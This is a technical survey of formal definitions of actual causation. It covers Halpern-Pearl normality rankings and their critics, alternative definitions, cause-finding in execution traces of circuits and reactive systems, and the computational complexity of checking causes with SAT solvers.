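Suppose a server leaks memory and its manual includes an instruction to restart it every evening. Operators have skipped the restart on most evenings for a year, with no harm because traffic was light. One evening traffic is heavy, the operator skips the restart again, and the server crashes. Without a normality ranking, the leak, the skipped restart and the heavy traffic are each a but-for cause of the crash.

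If the specification sets the ranking, a world in which the operator restarts the server is more normal than the actual one, so the skipped restart remains a cause. If statistics set the ranking, restarting is the unusual event, so the skipped restart is no longer a cause. The leak isn't a cause either, since the server always leaks, which leaves only the heavy traffic. Under a statistical ranking, a breach of procedure therefore stops counting as a cause once it becomes routine, which is a strong reason not to rely on such a ranking alone after an accident.

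Specifications have gaps, though, and custom often fills them. In an example that Halpern adapts from Hall, any of 100 doctors could have treated a patient, but only one was assigned to him, and none treated him. Without a ranking, each doctor's failure to treat him is a cause of his staying ill. Doctors normally treat only the patients assigned to them, so with a ranking, the assigned doctor's omission can be the only one of the 100 that counts as a cause. Similarly, an investigator would ask why the engineer on call did not respond to an alarm, but not why her colleagues at home did not. What counts as normal here changes with the rota.

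Halpern's theory does not specify which source should take priority. An investigator can at least report the causes found without a ranking, then state which ones the ranking removes and whose standard it uses. In the server example, readers would then see that the skipped restart made a difference, even if they disagree about whether to blame the operator.

The ranking also works less well for successes than for failures. A failure usually involves something abnormal, so many of the relevant alternatives are at least as normal as what happened. When everything goes as it should, there may be no such alternative. Rosenberg and Glymour discuss a gardener who waters her plants as usual. A world in which she neglects them is less normal, so under the ranking her watering does not count as a cause of their survival. Halpern instead grades causes by their most normal witness and excludes none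 outright. Neglecting to water plants is more normal than the sun failing to shine, so the watering is a better cause than the sunlight.

### When the ranking removes a good witness

Rosenberg and Glymour's most damaging objection concerns Suzy and Billy, whose story is equivalent to that of the two updates. In the updates story, the 2015 witness against team A holds CB at 0 in a world where team A releases nothing and team B's update is installed but does not crash the service. By the equations, this cannot happen without outside interference, just as the client cannot send its burst without the limiter. If the ranking excludes the client witness for that reason, it seems it should exclude this one too. Team A's release is then no longer a cause by itself, and the two releases are a joint cause.

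Halpern acknowledges the danger, but says that a world in which Billy throws and misses does not seem so abnormal, even if we presume he is accurate. Rosenberg and Glymour think he is simply assuming the judgement of normality that his account needs. Grading causes by the normality of their witnesses doesn't help either, because in the most normal witness neither child throws, and that again makes the two throws a joint cause.

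In another proposal, Halpern prefers the witness that requires the fewest interventions. Holding a variable at its actual value then counts against a witness, although the 2015 definition relies on this step. For the two updates, the result is a tie, because the witness against team A needs two interventions (on A and CB) and the witness against both teams also needs two (on A and B). Rosenberg and Glymour conclude that the plain 2015 definition handles this case well and that each supplement makes it worse.

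A modeller can avoid the conflict by using the 2005 definition with the normality ranking. Under that definition, the witness that makes team A a cause is a normal world in which neither team releases anything. But using it brings back the older definitions' other problems, such as the one in the blocked railway tracks example.

The dispute continues. In *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, Beckers (2026) examines seven definitions that Holger Andreas and Mario Günther have published since 2020. The earlier definitions distinguish switches from pre-emption by the structure of the model, and the later ones by which events are deviant, meaning contrary to a default. Beckers argues that the later approach gives the wrong verdict on pre-emption whenever the backup process is not deviant.

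Halpern's ranking has a similar problem with the standby pump from the discussion of redundant plant. The witness that makes the main pump a cause has both pumps stopped, which is abnormal if the standby pump is reliable. Under the ranking, the main pump would therefore not count as a cause of the plant staying cool, although that pump did all the cooling.

### Whether more detail can keep reversing the answer

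If adding variables can change a verdict once, perhaps adding more can change it back. Halpern proved in 2014 that under the 2005 definition this can go on forever, even if every new model is a conservative extension of the last. The construction starts with two unrelated variables, A and B, both equal to 1:

1. Add X, which is actually 1, and let B drop to 0 only if A and X are both 0. If an analyst holds X at 0, B depends on A, so A = 1 becomes a cause of B = 1.
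2. Add Y, which copies X. Now B drops to 0 if A, X and Y are all 0, and also if A is 1 while X and Y differ. A witness has to bring both X and Y to 0. But the sufficiency clause then requires checking what happens if only one of them returns to 1. They differ, so B drops to 0 even though A is 1, and A = 1 is no longer a cause.
3. Add another pair of variables in the same way, and repeat.

Halpern calls this disconcerting but doubts that it matters in practice. Each time A = 1 becomes a cause, the witness gives a new variable an abnormal value. He therefore assumes that a world is not at least as normal as the actual world if a new variable in it departs from its equation, as evaluated in the actual context. Under this assumption, adding variables can stop a single event from being a cause but can't make it one, so the change is permanent. A group of events can become a cause only if a smaller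 group was a cause before, and once it stops being a cause, it can't become one again.

He admits that this is a strong assumption because it treats what actually happened as the normal case for the new variables. But he thinks it is often reasonable, because people tend to leave out variables that have their expected values. If a missing detail mattered in ordinary circumstances, someone would probably have noticed it.

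The theorem is about the 2005 definition, and the same assumption would cause a problem for the 2015 definition. When an investigator adds CA and CB to the coarse model of the two updates, the witness that makes team A's release a cause by itself holds CB at 0 even though CB's equation gives 1. The assumption excludes that witness, so the verdict would be stable only because the new information from the log could not improve it.

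### Beckers's definition based on sufficiency

In 2021 Beckers proposed a rival definition in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*. He combined six notions of sufficiency with two of necessity to get twelve definitions, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 version. He argues that the clauses in the 2001 and 2005 versions do not express sufficiency, because the contingency set can have values that never occurred, and a set of events that did not all happen can't have been sufficient for the outcome.

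The definition he recommends is a different one of the twelve. Roughly, X = x is a cause of Y = y if there is a set W of other variables, held at their actual values w, such that:

1. X = x and W = w are together sufficient for Y = y along some network N of variables.
2. For some other value x′, X = x′ and W = w are not sufficient for Y = y along N or any part of it.

"Sufficient along N" means that the chosen values and the equations for the variables in N guarantee the outcome, whatever values the variables outside N take.

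This gives a different verdict from the 2015 definition on Rosenberg and Glymour's obedient gang, where the follower shoots if the leader does (Y = X) and the victim dies if either shoots (Z = X OR Y). To test the follower's shot, let W be empty and let N contain only Z. The equation for Z then guarantees the death if Y is 1, whatever the leader does, but not if Y is 0, because the leader might not have shot. The follower's shot is therefore a cause, whereas under the 2015 definition it is not even part of one.

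The 2015 definition keeps the leader's shot in place, whereas Beckers's second condition leaves open whether he shot, since X is in neither W nor N. Beckers's condition answers Rosenberg and Glymour's moral objection, but it also applies to their machine, where a component that outputs a fault only because another component forces it to would count as a cause, even though replacing it would not repair the machine.

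Beckers compared the candidate definitions mostly on Halpern and Pearl's examples, to avoid relying on his own intuitions. His definition still applies only to a model that someone has already built.

### Causes without causal models

Halpern and Pass try to remove the dependence on causal models altogether. They restate the 2015 definition for any theory that specifies what would have happened if something had been different. In their version, A is a cause of B if:

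1. A and B are both true.
2. There is a true statement C, from a permitted set, such that if A were false and C were true, B would be false.
3. No logically weaker statement than A would do.

C serves as the contingency set. In the example of the two updates, C could be "team B's update did not crash the service". If C and the cause can each only be a list of variables' values joined by "and", the new definition agrees with the 2015 one in causal models.

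The new version also applies to Lewis's possible worlds, and to causes that involve a person's beliefs or are stated with "or". It can handle cases where a change implies a different past. Suppose team B would have held back its update only if the whole company had frozen releases. In the closest world without team B's release, team A releases nothing either and the service stays up, so team B's release counts as a cause. An investigator who does not want this result can include the actual background conditions in C. *Counterfactual Spaces* departs further from causal models and defines counterfactuals without requiring interventions.

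The choice of variables is partly a choice of which statements to permit as C, and permitting too many makes the definition useless. Take any true statement A and any outcome B, and let C be "A is true or B is false". C is true because A is, but if A were false and C were still true, B would have to be false. If every such C were permitted, every true statement would satisfy the second condition for every outcome.

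Milder choices can also change the verdict. In Halpern and Pass's example, Bob is in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a secret 100-digit code. He runs away and it explodes. Under the 2015 definition, running away is a cause, because he could have prevented the explosion by doing something else. If Halpern and Pass allow no "or" or "not" in C, the verdict depends on what Bob would have typed if he had stayed. Running away is then a cause if he knew the code but not if he didn't, which seems better. But if the code has only one digit, they think the 2015 verdict is arguably right, and the stricter rule can fail to give it.

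The second antidote story remains a problem. C can be "the coffee contains poison", which is true, and if the coffee had still been poisoned but the bodyguard had added no antidote, the victim would have died. Without a ranking or some other limit on C, the antidote still counts as a cause of the victim's survival.

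## Finding causes in the execution traces of programs and circuits

An execution trace lists the value of each signal or program variable at every step of a run. It gives an investigator a ready-made list of events that might be causes, which avoids some of the arguments about which variables to include.

Engineers often get such a trace from a model checker, a program that searches the possible executions of a system model for one that violates a precise specification. If it finds one, it returns that execution as a failing trace. In their survey *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) note that a failing trace shows that a system goes wrong but explains little about why.

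Even locating the failure in a trace can be hard. *Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a circuit that handles transactions. After a transaction ends, no new one may start until the circuit has signalled a valid status and is ready. To find a violation, an engineer has to compare four signals across several steps, and traces can run to thousands of steps. The engineer who checks a design is often not the one who wrote it. Before anyone can repair the design, she has to find the step at which the trace violates the specification and the condition that failed.

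### Red dots on a trace

Beer and colleagues treat the value of each signal at each step as a separate variable. They look for the causes of the first failure, and IBM's verification tool RuleBase PE marks these causes with red dots on the trace. In the transaction example, the signal START is 1 at step 9. Changing it to 0 would remove the violation, so that entry gets a dot.

Their definition applies only to what they call bottom values. A signal has a bottom value if it is 0 where a 1 would help to satisfy the specification, or 1 where a 0 would help. A bottom value is a cause of the first failure if an analyst can change some set of other bottom values, possibly none, so that:

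1. the trace still violates the specification by the same step, and
2. changing the suspected value as well removes the violation.

The other changed values are the contingency set. Suppose an oven's specification requires the fan to be on and the door to be closed whenever the heater is on. The table shows a three-step trace, with the causes in bold.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
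| Heater on | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| Fan on | 1 | **0** | 0 |
| Door closed | 0 | **0** | 1 |

The first violation is at step 2. Step 3 also violates the specification, but the method ignores later failures to keep the display simple.

- Heater at step 2: switching it off removes the violation, so this is a but-for cause.
- Fan at step 2: switching it on is not enough, because the door is still open. If we suppose that the door was closed, the trace still violates the specification, and switching on the fan then removes the violation. The fan's being off is therefore a cause.
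- Door at step 2: the same reasoning applies with the fan and the door swapped.
- Door at step 1: the open door could have mattered only if the heater had been on. The heater's 0 at step 1 is not a bottom value, so the analyst may not change it, and the open door is not a cause.

Without the restriction to bottom values, the door at step 1 would count as a cause, because an analyst could switch the heater on at step 1 and off at step 2, which would make the violation depend on the door at step 1. This is the same kind of far-fetched witness as the unfired shot in the prisoner example, and the restriction rules out both.

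Beer and colleagues show that finding the exact set of causes is NP-complete, which is a problem for an interactive tool. Their algorithm approximates the set in time proportional to the length of the trace and the size of the specification. It works from the whole specification down to its parts and follows only the parts that are false. In the oven trace, the condition is true at step 1, so the algorithm marks nothing there. At step 2, the condition and all its parts are false, so it marks all three values.

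The algorithm marks every cause with a dot, but it occasionally marks a value that is not a cause. Suppose the specification requires a to stay at 1 until a period begins in which b stays at 1 until c becomes 1. On the actual trace, a is 1 at the first step and everything else is 0. The algorithm marks b at the first step, although changing b could not have made a difference. Setting b to 1 would only have allowed c to become 1 as late as the second step, and a being 1 at the first step already allowed that.

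The tool marked traces of up to 5,000 steps in less than 2 seconds for a specification that concerned one step at a time. For the transaction specification, it took 70 seconds to mark a trace of 1,000 steps. The dots matched the exact set of causes in all the realistic cases that Beer and colleagues tested, and Chockler, one of the tool's designers, writes that they match in all but contrived examples. The designers report that the dots help users understand failures much faster, but they give no measurements.

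### What the dots leave out

This method drops two parts of the Halpern-Pearl definition. It uses no equations between the variables, so changing START at step 9 changes no other entry in the trace, although in the real circuit it might affect everything afterwards. Every cause is a single event, so the minimality condition AC3 is satisfied automatically.

The method doesn't use equations. It needs only the trace and the specification, so it also works on traces from simulations. The dots show where the trace violates the specification, but they don't show what is wrong with the design. If the oven's controller switches the fan off whenever the door opens, for example, an engineer cannot learn this from the dots. *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (Parreaux, Piribauer and Baier, 2023) adds that changing values in a trace can amount to changing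 the system, because the original system may be unable to produce the altered trace.

The dots also do not show which values form a joint cause. Under the 2015 definition, the heater being on in the oven trace is a cause by itself, while the fan being off and the door being open are a joint cause, but all three values get the same red dot.

### Feedback, endless runs and order

An analyst who wants to include the system's own behaviour needs equations that connect one step to the next. Halpern and Pearl's time stamps keep such a model acyclic even if the system has feedback, but they require a separate copy of each variable for every step, so a system with 10 variables that runs for 1,000 steps needs 10,000 variables.

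Some requirements can be violated only by an infinite run. For example, no finite run violates the requirement that a program eventually answers every request, because the answer might still come. To show a violation, the model checker returns a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats endlessly. If a signal p should eventually become 1 but stays at 0, then each of its infinitely many zeros is a but-for cause. RuleBase PE unrolls the loop enough times to get the same verdict as on the endless run, then marks the causes with dots on the first copy. But as Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Synthesis of Temporal Causality*, marking an event in the loop doesn't show whether it matters only once or on every repetition.

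Time-stamped variables also make it awkward to say that the order of events was a cause. In such a model, a car entering a railway crossing at step 4 is a different event from the car entering at step 5, even if all that matters is whether it entered before the train left. Chockler notes that expressing order requires extra variables, much as the model of the two updates needed CB. Leue (2019) lists as one limitation of the simple but-for test that it does not explicitly account for order.

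### Causality checking

In *Causality Checking for Complex System Models* (2012; conference version 2013), Leitner-Fischer and Leue describe a cause as a pattern of events. A pattern can specify which events occurred, which did not, and in what order. To test a pattern, they compare the failing trace only with other traces that the system can produce.

A railway crossing illustrates the method. A gate should close when a train approaches, but it can fail. The hazard is that a car and a train are on the crossing at the same time. The table compares some of the possible traces.

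| Trace | Hazard? | Consequence for the analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train approaches, car approaches, gate fails, car enters, train enters | Yes | These events are a candidate cause |
| The same events, but the car approaches before the train | Yes | The order of the two approaches does not matter |
| The same as the first, but the car leaves before the train enters | No | The car's failure to leave is part of the cause |
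| One train passes safely, then a second approaches, the gate fails, and the waiting car and the second train enter | Yes | The first train's passage is unnecessary |

Leitner-Fischer and Leue adapt the three conditions of the Halpern-Pearl definition to patterns:

- AC1: the pattern occurs on some trace with the hazard.
- AC2: some trace without the pattern avoids the hazard, and every trace with the pattern has the hazard, whatever else happens on it.
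- AC3: no smaller pattern would do.

The third trace in the table violates the second half of AC2, because it contains every event in the candidate cause but no hazard. The method repairs the pattern by adding the condition that the car does not leave between its own entry and the train's, so the absence of an event becomes part of the cause. A separate test then checks whether the order of each pair of events matters. If the hazard also occurs with the pair reversed, the method drops that order from the pattern.

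The model of the crossing has 133 states and 237 transitions, and the tool found 47 traces with the hazard. It reduced these to two causal patterns, which an engineer can read much more easily. In one of them, the gate fails at some point, a train approaches, a car approaches and then enters, and the car does not leave before the train enters.

The first half of AC2 is a weak test, however. If a trace ends as soon as the hazard occurs, stopping one event earlier normally gives a trace without the hazard, which is enough to pass. Most rejected candidates therefore fail one of the other conditions. The resulting patterns are closer to ordered minimal cut sets than to causes under the 2015 definition, and Leitner-Fischer (2015), in *Causality Checking of Safety-Critical Software and Systems*, shows how to draw them as fault trees. They include the fault that started the failure and every event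 needed to carry it through the system, such as the train's approach.

Comparing traces can also make a side effect look like a cause. Bozzano (2017), in *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems*, warns that when a fault has several effects, an analysis may list one effect among the causes of another. Suppose an electrical fault always lights a warning lamp and then stops a pump. Every trace in which the pump stops also contains the lit lamp. Removing the bulb would show that the pump stops anyway, but comparing traces cannot show this if the model has no trace with a missing bulb. Bozzano thinks a solution would have to use more than traces.

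Testing for absent events also takes memory, because the tool has to store traces that avoid the hazard as well as those that reach it. Leitner-Fischer and Leue let users switch this test off. Later work extended the approach. *Causality for General LTL-definable Properties* (2019) covers specifications about endless runs as well as hazards that occur at a definite step. *(De-)Composing Causality in Labeled Transition Systems* (Caltais, Leue and Mousavi, 2016) shows how to look for causes in each component separately if the components do not communicate.

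### Components that break their contracts

Many systems contain components from different suppliers, and an investigator may have their logs but not their source code. Suppose an importer must send only valid records, a database writer must reject invalid ones, and a monitor must report its status every second. The importer sends an invalid record, the writer stores it, the monitor reports late, and the database becomes corrupt. Each component has broken its contract, the specification of what it should do, but not every breach necessarily caused the corruption.

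Gregor Gössler, Daniel Le Métayer and Jean-Baptiste Raclet published a method for such cases in 2010, and Gössler developed it further with several co-authors. *Programs as Actual Causes* (2015) describes how the analyst replaces a faulty component's logged behaviour with what the component would have done if it had followed its contract. If the system's failure then disappears, the component's breach was a necessary cause.

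In the example, a correct importer would have sent a valid record, and a correct writer would have rejected the invalid one. Replacing either component's behaviour with correct behaviour prevents the corruption, so both breaches are necessary causes. The corruption still occurs when the monitor's behaviour is replaced, so its late report is not a cause. The analyst can also replace the behaviour of several components at once, which is needed when either of two breaches would have been enough to cause the failure.

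The Halpern-Pearl definition lets an analyst try any alternative value for a suspected cause, whereas here the contract determines the alternative. This resembles a normality ranking based on the specification, and it helps decide which supplier should be held responsible for a failure. It also means that a component that satisfied its contract cannot be a cause. If the writer's contract had not required it to check records, the analysis would identify only the importer as a cause, even though a better contract for the writer would have prevented the corruption.

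It is hard to work out how the other components would have reacted, because the log shows what the writer did with an invalid record, not what it would have done with a valid one. *Programs as Actual Causes* reports that Wang and colleagues found a case in which the method missed some causes because it did not fully capture one component's effect on another. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) instead bases its analysis on the programs themselves, which requires access to them. It also separates causes from blame, since blame may depend on intention and on whether an agent had a choice.

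According to Baier and colleagues, Gössler and Le Métayer argue that the Halpern-Pearl definition is not the ideal starting point for verification because it deals with separate true-or-false statements rather than whole traces. Gössler and Jean-Bernard Stefani later worked on a more general version, in which the analyst supplies a "counterfactual builder", a rule that specifies which alternative traces to consider.

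### Causes as properties of a whole trace

Norine Coenen and colleagues proposed temporal causality in 2022 for reactive systems, which keep receiving inputs and producing outputs. In their approach, a cause is a property of the whole input sequence, such as "the client sends requests infinitely often". A single property can describe infinitely many events, which avoids having to mark each one.

Finkbeiner and colleagues restate the definition. On an actual trace, a property C of the inputs is a cause of an effect E if:

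1. C and E both hold on the actual trace.
2. E does not hold on the closest traces on which C does not hold.
3. No stronger property, meaning one that fewer input sequences satisfy, meets the first two conditions.

Trace A is at least as close to the actual trace as trace B if every input changed in A is also changed in B. This is a version of Lewis's closest possible worlds, with the system's traces as the worlds.

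An arbiter shares a resource among several clients and grants access only on request. In an example execution, all the clients send requests at every step, and client 0 gets access at least once. Three properties might seem to explain why client 0 gets access.

| Suggested cause | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Client 0 requests at every step | Not a cause | If it skips one request, it still gets access at another step |
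| Client 0 requests at least once | Cause | If it never sends a request, it never gets access |
| Client 0 requests at least once, or client 1 sends no request at the first step | Not a cause | The second property is stronger and is enough |

The second condition has a problem with infinite traces. Suppose the effect is that client 0 gets access infinitely often. To prevent this, its requests would have to stop at some point. Stopping after 100 steps changes fewer inputs than stopping after 10, and stopping after 1,000 changes fewer still, so there is no closest trace. The condition would then hold trivially, because there would be nothing to check.

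Coenen and colleagues avoided this by adding requirements to the measure of closeness, but these made causes harder to compute. Finkbeiner and colleagues instead change the condition to require that, for every input sequence without C, there is a trace at least as close to the actual one that has neither C nor E. The analyst can still check a trace on which the requests stop and client 0 loses access, however late the requests stop. The new definition agrees with the old one when closest traces always exist and the same inputs always produce the actual trace.

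### Contingencies on a trace

Temporal causality can also include a contingency set based on the 2015 definition. After changing the inputs, an analyst may reset some outputs at any step to their values at that step on the actual trace. The system then continues from the state with the resulting outputs.

In the story of the two updates, suppose the service goes down one step after an update crashes it. If we change the inputs so that team A releases nothing, team B's update causes a crash. We may then reset the output "team B's update has crashed the service" to 0, its actual value, and continue from a state in which nothing has gone wrong. With this reset, the service stays up, so the outage depended on team A's release. This is the same witness as before, with CB held at 0.

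The results are guaranteed to be meaningful only if no two states of the system have the same outputs, because otherwise the outputs would not determine which state to continue from. Many systems do not meet this requirement, and the tools for finding temporal causes let users turn contingencies off. But without contingencies, the analysis can miss causes in cases of pre-emption, just as the but-for test does.

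### What the tools have computed

An earlier tool, CATS, checks whether a suggested property is a cause, and can find causes by filling gaps in a template that the user provides. Finkbeiner and colleagues built CORP, which computes the cause directly. An input sequence satisfies the cause exactly when the effect holds on every trace that is at least as close to the actual trace as that sequence is. CORP represents the set of sequences that satisfy the cause as an automaton, a finite machine that reads an endless sequence and accepts or rejects it.

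In an arbiter with four clients and 46 states, CORP took 33 seconds to find the cause of client 0 getting access infinitely often. The resulting automaton had 214 states, but the researchers worked out by hand that it meant only that client 0 sends requests infinitely often. With the older measure of closeness, CORP did not finish within a minute. In one cause-checking test on an arbiter, CATS took about 23 seconds and CORP took 0.11 seconds.

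They also tried CORP on faulty circuits that a neural network had designed. In one case, the cause of the failure was four input values over the first three steps. One input was off at the first two steps and on at the third, and another was off at the second. Changing any one of the four would have produced a trace that satisfied the specification. An engineer could act on an explanation this short, but some other causes needed automata with up to 60 states.

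The number of states had little effect on CORP's running time in tests on random systems with 10 to 1,000 states, but the traces in these tests were at most 10 steps long. These systems are small by industrial standards, since a circuit with just 20 bits of memory can have over a million states. The red-dot method can handle much longer traces because it doesn't examine the circuit.

### Choosing what counts as close

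Parreaux and colleagues use simpler causes, which are sets of states that the system passed through, and measure the distance between runs as a number. They show that checking such causes takes polynomial time under three common measures. One counts the steps at which two runs differ, another depends on how long they stay the same, and the third counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run into the other.

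In their example, a driver leaves a motorway at exit B, drives straight across a town and gets stuck in traffic on the access road opposite. She could have taken another exit and turned towards the same access road. But if the distance between runs is the number of steps at which the direction of travel differs, the runs closest to hers take exit A or C and then go straight across, which avoids the traffic. Under that measure, taking exit B was a cause of the delay.

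This verdict seems right if she was crossing the town by whichever road lay ahead. It seems wrong if she needed that particular access road, because she would have ended up there from any exit. Choosing a measure therefore involves an assumption about what would have stayed the same, much like choosing which variables to hold fixed in the Halpern-Pearl definition.

*Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025) studies the mathematical properties of temporal causes and how hard they are to compute. *TempoBench* (2025) uses temporal causes to test whether language models can identify why a system behaved as it did. In one of its examples, a music player issues a play command at step 3. The full cause on the trace includes many inputs besides the press of the play button at step 2, because earlier inputs had to bring the player into the right state. From the specification alone, the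 button press seems to be enough. *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (2026) studies sufficient reasons for what such systems do, rather than temporal causes.

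## The computational cost of checking a cause

Most of the trace tools save time by leaving out part of the definition, such as the equations or the contingency set. Applying the whole definition can take far longer. In the story of the two updates, we could hold three variables fixed, which gave eight contingency sets to test. Each additional variable doubles the number, so n variables give 2ⁿ sets. A model with 36 variables has 35 besides the suspected cause, which give about 34 billion sets. A computer that tested a million sets a second would need more than nine hours to test them all, and tens of trillions of years for a model with 91 variables.

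The search can stop as soon as it finds a witness, so it takes longest when the suspected event is not a cause and every set fails. Checking minimality adds more work because a group of ten events has 1,022 smaller groups, and each may need its own search.

### How hard the problem is

A faster method than trying every set might exist, so computer scientists classify problems by how hard they are for any method. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can verify quickly. Under the 2015 definition, the problem of deciding whether a single event is a cause is in NP. The proof is the witness, which a computer can verify by solving the equations once and checking the outcome, although finding the witness may still be slow.

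A problem is in the class co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof. Checking whether a group of events is minimal under the 2015 definition is one such problem, because a smaller group and its witness prove that the group is not minimal.

The next level up contains Σ₂ᴾ ("sigma-two-P"), where a "yes" has a short proof but verifying the proof is a co-NP problem. The 2005 definition leads to such problems. Its sufficiency clause requires the outcome to hold for every subset of W and every subset of Z, so verifying one witness for a single event in the 36-variable model can take 34 billion interventions. Π₂ᴾ contains the complementary problems, where a "no" has a short proof that is just as hard to verify.

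The class D₁ᴾ contains questions that combine an NP question with a co-NP question, where the answer is "yes" only if both parts hold. For example, the largest group of mutual acquaintances in a network has exactly ten members if there is a group of ten (an NP question) and no group of eleven (a co-NP question). In *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014) extended this class to higher levels, so that D₂ᴾ combines a Σ₂ᴾ question with a Π₂ᴾ question.

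The table shows how hard it is to check a suspected cause when variables can have any number of values. Every entry except "automatic" names a class for which the problem is complete, which means that a fast method for solving it would also solve every other problem in the class quickly.

| Version | AC2 | AC3 | Any group of events | Single event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | Σ₂ᴾ | Automatic | Σ₂ᴾ | Σ₂ᴾ |
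| 2005 | Σ₂ᴾ | Π₂ᴾ | D₂ᴾ | Σ₂ᴾ |
| 2015 | NP | co-NP | D₁ᴾ | NP |

The complexity result for the 2001 version of the definition comes from Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2002, online 2013), who summarise it in *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach*. Every cause under that version is a single event, so AC3 requires no extra computation. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues proved the results for the 2005 version, which allows causes made of several events and so makes checking AC3 a hard problem in itself.

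Halpern proved the complexity results for the 2015 definition. Under this definition, the sufficiency clause holds automatically, so a computer can verify a witness without checking every subset, and the complexity of checking AC2 drops from Σ₂ᴾ to NP. AC3 requires every smaller group to fail AC2, so the complexity of checking it also drops, from Π₂ᴾ to co-NP.

If every variable has only two values, the 2001 version is also NP-complete, because one can always choose a witness for which restoring the suspected cause also restores every variable in Z. Returning subsets of Z to their actual values then changes nothing, so a single check is enough. The 2005 version is no easier with two-valued variables, because its clause also covers every subset of W.

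### Why a fast method is unlikely

Halpern shows that checking a cause is at least as hard as satisfiability, a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. He turns any formula ψ with variables X1 to Xn into a causal model:

- X0 = U, where U is 0 in the actual context
- Xi = X0 for each of the variables X1 to Xn
- Y = X0 AND ψ

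The actual value of every variable is 0. To test whether X0 = 0 is a cause of Y = 0, we change X0 to 1. All the other X variables then become 1, except those we hold at 0. Choosing a contingency set therefore means choosing which variables in ψ are false, and Y becomes 1 exactly when that choice makes ψ true. So X0 = 0 is a cause if and only if ψ is satisfiable.

For example, let ψ be "X1 or X2, but not both". If we hold nothing fixed, X1 and X2 are both 1, and ψ is false. If we hold X1 at 0, ψ is true and Y changes to 1, so {X1} is the contingency set. A method that could quickly check causes in every model could also quickly solve every satisfiability problem, which no known method can do.

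These results describe the worst case, and some kinds of model are easier to check. Checking is fast for fault trees under the 2015 version. Eiter and Lukasiewicz found that it is also fast under the 2001 version if the relevant part of the model forms a tree leading to the outcome and each variable has a limited number of inputs and values. They also give a quick way to remove variables that can't affect the verdict, such as those with no path to the outcome.

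Computing a degree of responsibility takes a small number of tests, each of which can be as hard as checking a cause. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues describe a binary search in which each test determines whether the degree is at least some value, which halves the range of possible values. Ten tests are enough to choose among about a thousand values.

### Turning the question into a formula

Halpern's proof turns a formula into a question about causes. One can also turn a question about causes into a formula and give that formula to a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. These solvers can be slow in the worst case, but decades of work have made them fast on many practical problems.

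*Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner, 2019) presents a way to check causes under the 2015 definition using a SAT solver. It applies to models where every variable is 0 or 1, so each suspected event has only one alternative value. The formula given to the solver describes a world in which the suspected cause has changed and the outcome has not occurred. Every other variable in that world either obeys its equation or keeps its actual value.

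For team A's release in the story of the two updates, all the lines in the table must be true together. The symbol ↔ means "has the same value as".

| Requirement | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| The service stays up | NOT F |
| The context is unchanged | UA AND UB |
| Team A releases nothing | NOT A |
| B obeys its equation or stays at 1 | (B ↔ UB) OR B |
| CA obeys its equation or stays at 1 | (CA ↔ A) OR CA |
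| CB obeys its equation or stays at 0 | (CB ↔ (B AND NOT CA)) OR NOT CB |
| F obeys its equation or stays at 1 | (F ↔ (CA OR CB)) OR F |

This example is small enough to solve by hand:

1. F is 0, so it has not stayed at 1 and must obey its equation. CA and CB are therefore both 0.
2. UB is 1, so B is 1 whether it obeys its equation or keeps its actual value.
3. A is 0, so CA = 0 obeys its equation.
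4. The equation for CB gives 1 AND NOT 0 = 1, but CB is 0. It must therefore be keeping its actual value.

The formula has a solution, so team A's release passes AC2, with CB in the contingency set. This is the witness we found earlier by trying all eight sets.

For team B's release, we replace "NOT A" with "NOT B" and let A follow its equation or stay at 1. Either way, A and CA are both 1. But by the first step, the service stays up only if CA is 0. This contradiction rules out every contingency set at once. Solvers similarly follow the consequences of each choice and discard many combinations together.

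### Contingency sets that are too large

The method's contingency set contains every variable whose value in the solution matches its actual value. For team A's release, this gives {B, CB}. B isn't needed, because it would have been 1 anyway, but including it doesn't change the verdict, since the definition doesn't require the smallest contingency set.

The number of variables held fixed affects the degree of responsibility, because the formula from Halpern's 2016 book counts them. Team A's release has degree 1/2 if the set is {CB} but would appear to have degree 1/3 if the set is {B, CB}. To find the smallest set, Ibrahim and colleagues go through every solution of the formula used to check the cause and remove the variables that would have had their actual values without being held. In one test on a model with 4,103 variables, the original set had more than 4,000 members when four were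 enough. Finding the smaller set tripled the running time, from about 6 seconds to 19.

Checking whether a group of suspected events is minimal also means going through the solutions of a second formula, which lets each event either keep its actual value or change. If we test both releases together, one solution has neither team releasing anything, and another has only team A's release missing. The latter shows that team A's release is enough by itself, so the pair fails AC3. This step is the method's weak point because a large model can have a huge number of solutions.

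### Tests on larger models

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the method on 12 models and 278 scenarios. Five of the models were short examples from the literature, such as the one about Suzy and Billy. An industrial partner supplied a security model of how an employee might steal a master encryption key. This model has 36 variables with three suspects and 91 with eight. Another model, with 41 variables, describes a leak in an undersea oil and gas system. The largest models were artificial trees, one of which they combined with another model to give 4,103 variables.

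Brute force failed on most of the reported queries for the 36-variable model because it took more than five minutes or used too much memory. The solver took less than 1.5 milliseconds on every master-key scenario. Brute force was faster when it could stop almost immediately. In one such query, the outcome changed with no variables held fixed and the suspected group was not minimal. Brute force took 0.14 milliseconds on it, and the solver took 0.72.

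The paper reports that checking a cause takes under 5 seconds for models with more than 4,000 variables. This holds for the version that checks AC2 and AC3 with a single formula, which took less than 4 seconds in the reported cases, but the basic version took up to 8 seconds.

A year later, *From Checking to Inference* replaced the search through all solutions with an optimisation problem, in which the solver changes as few of the suspected events as possible. For the two releases, the best solution changes only team A's, so the solver rejects the pair and identifies the smaller cause inside it. An investigator can submit a long list of suspected events and get back a minimal cause, if the list contains one.

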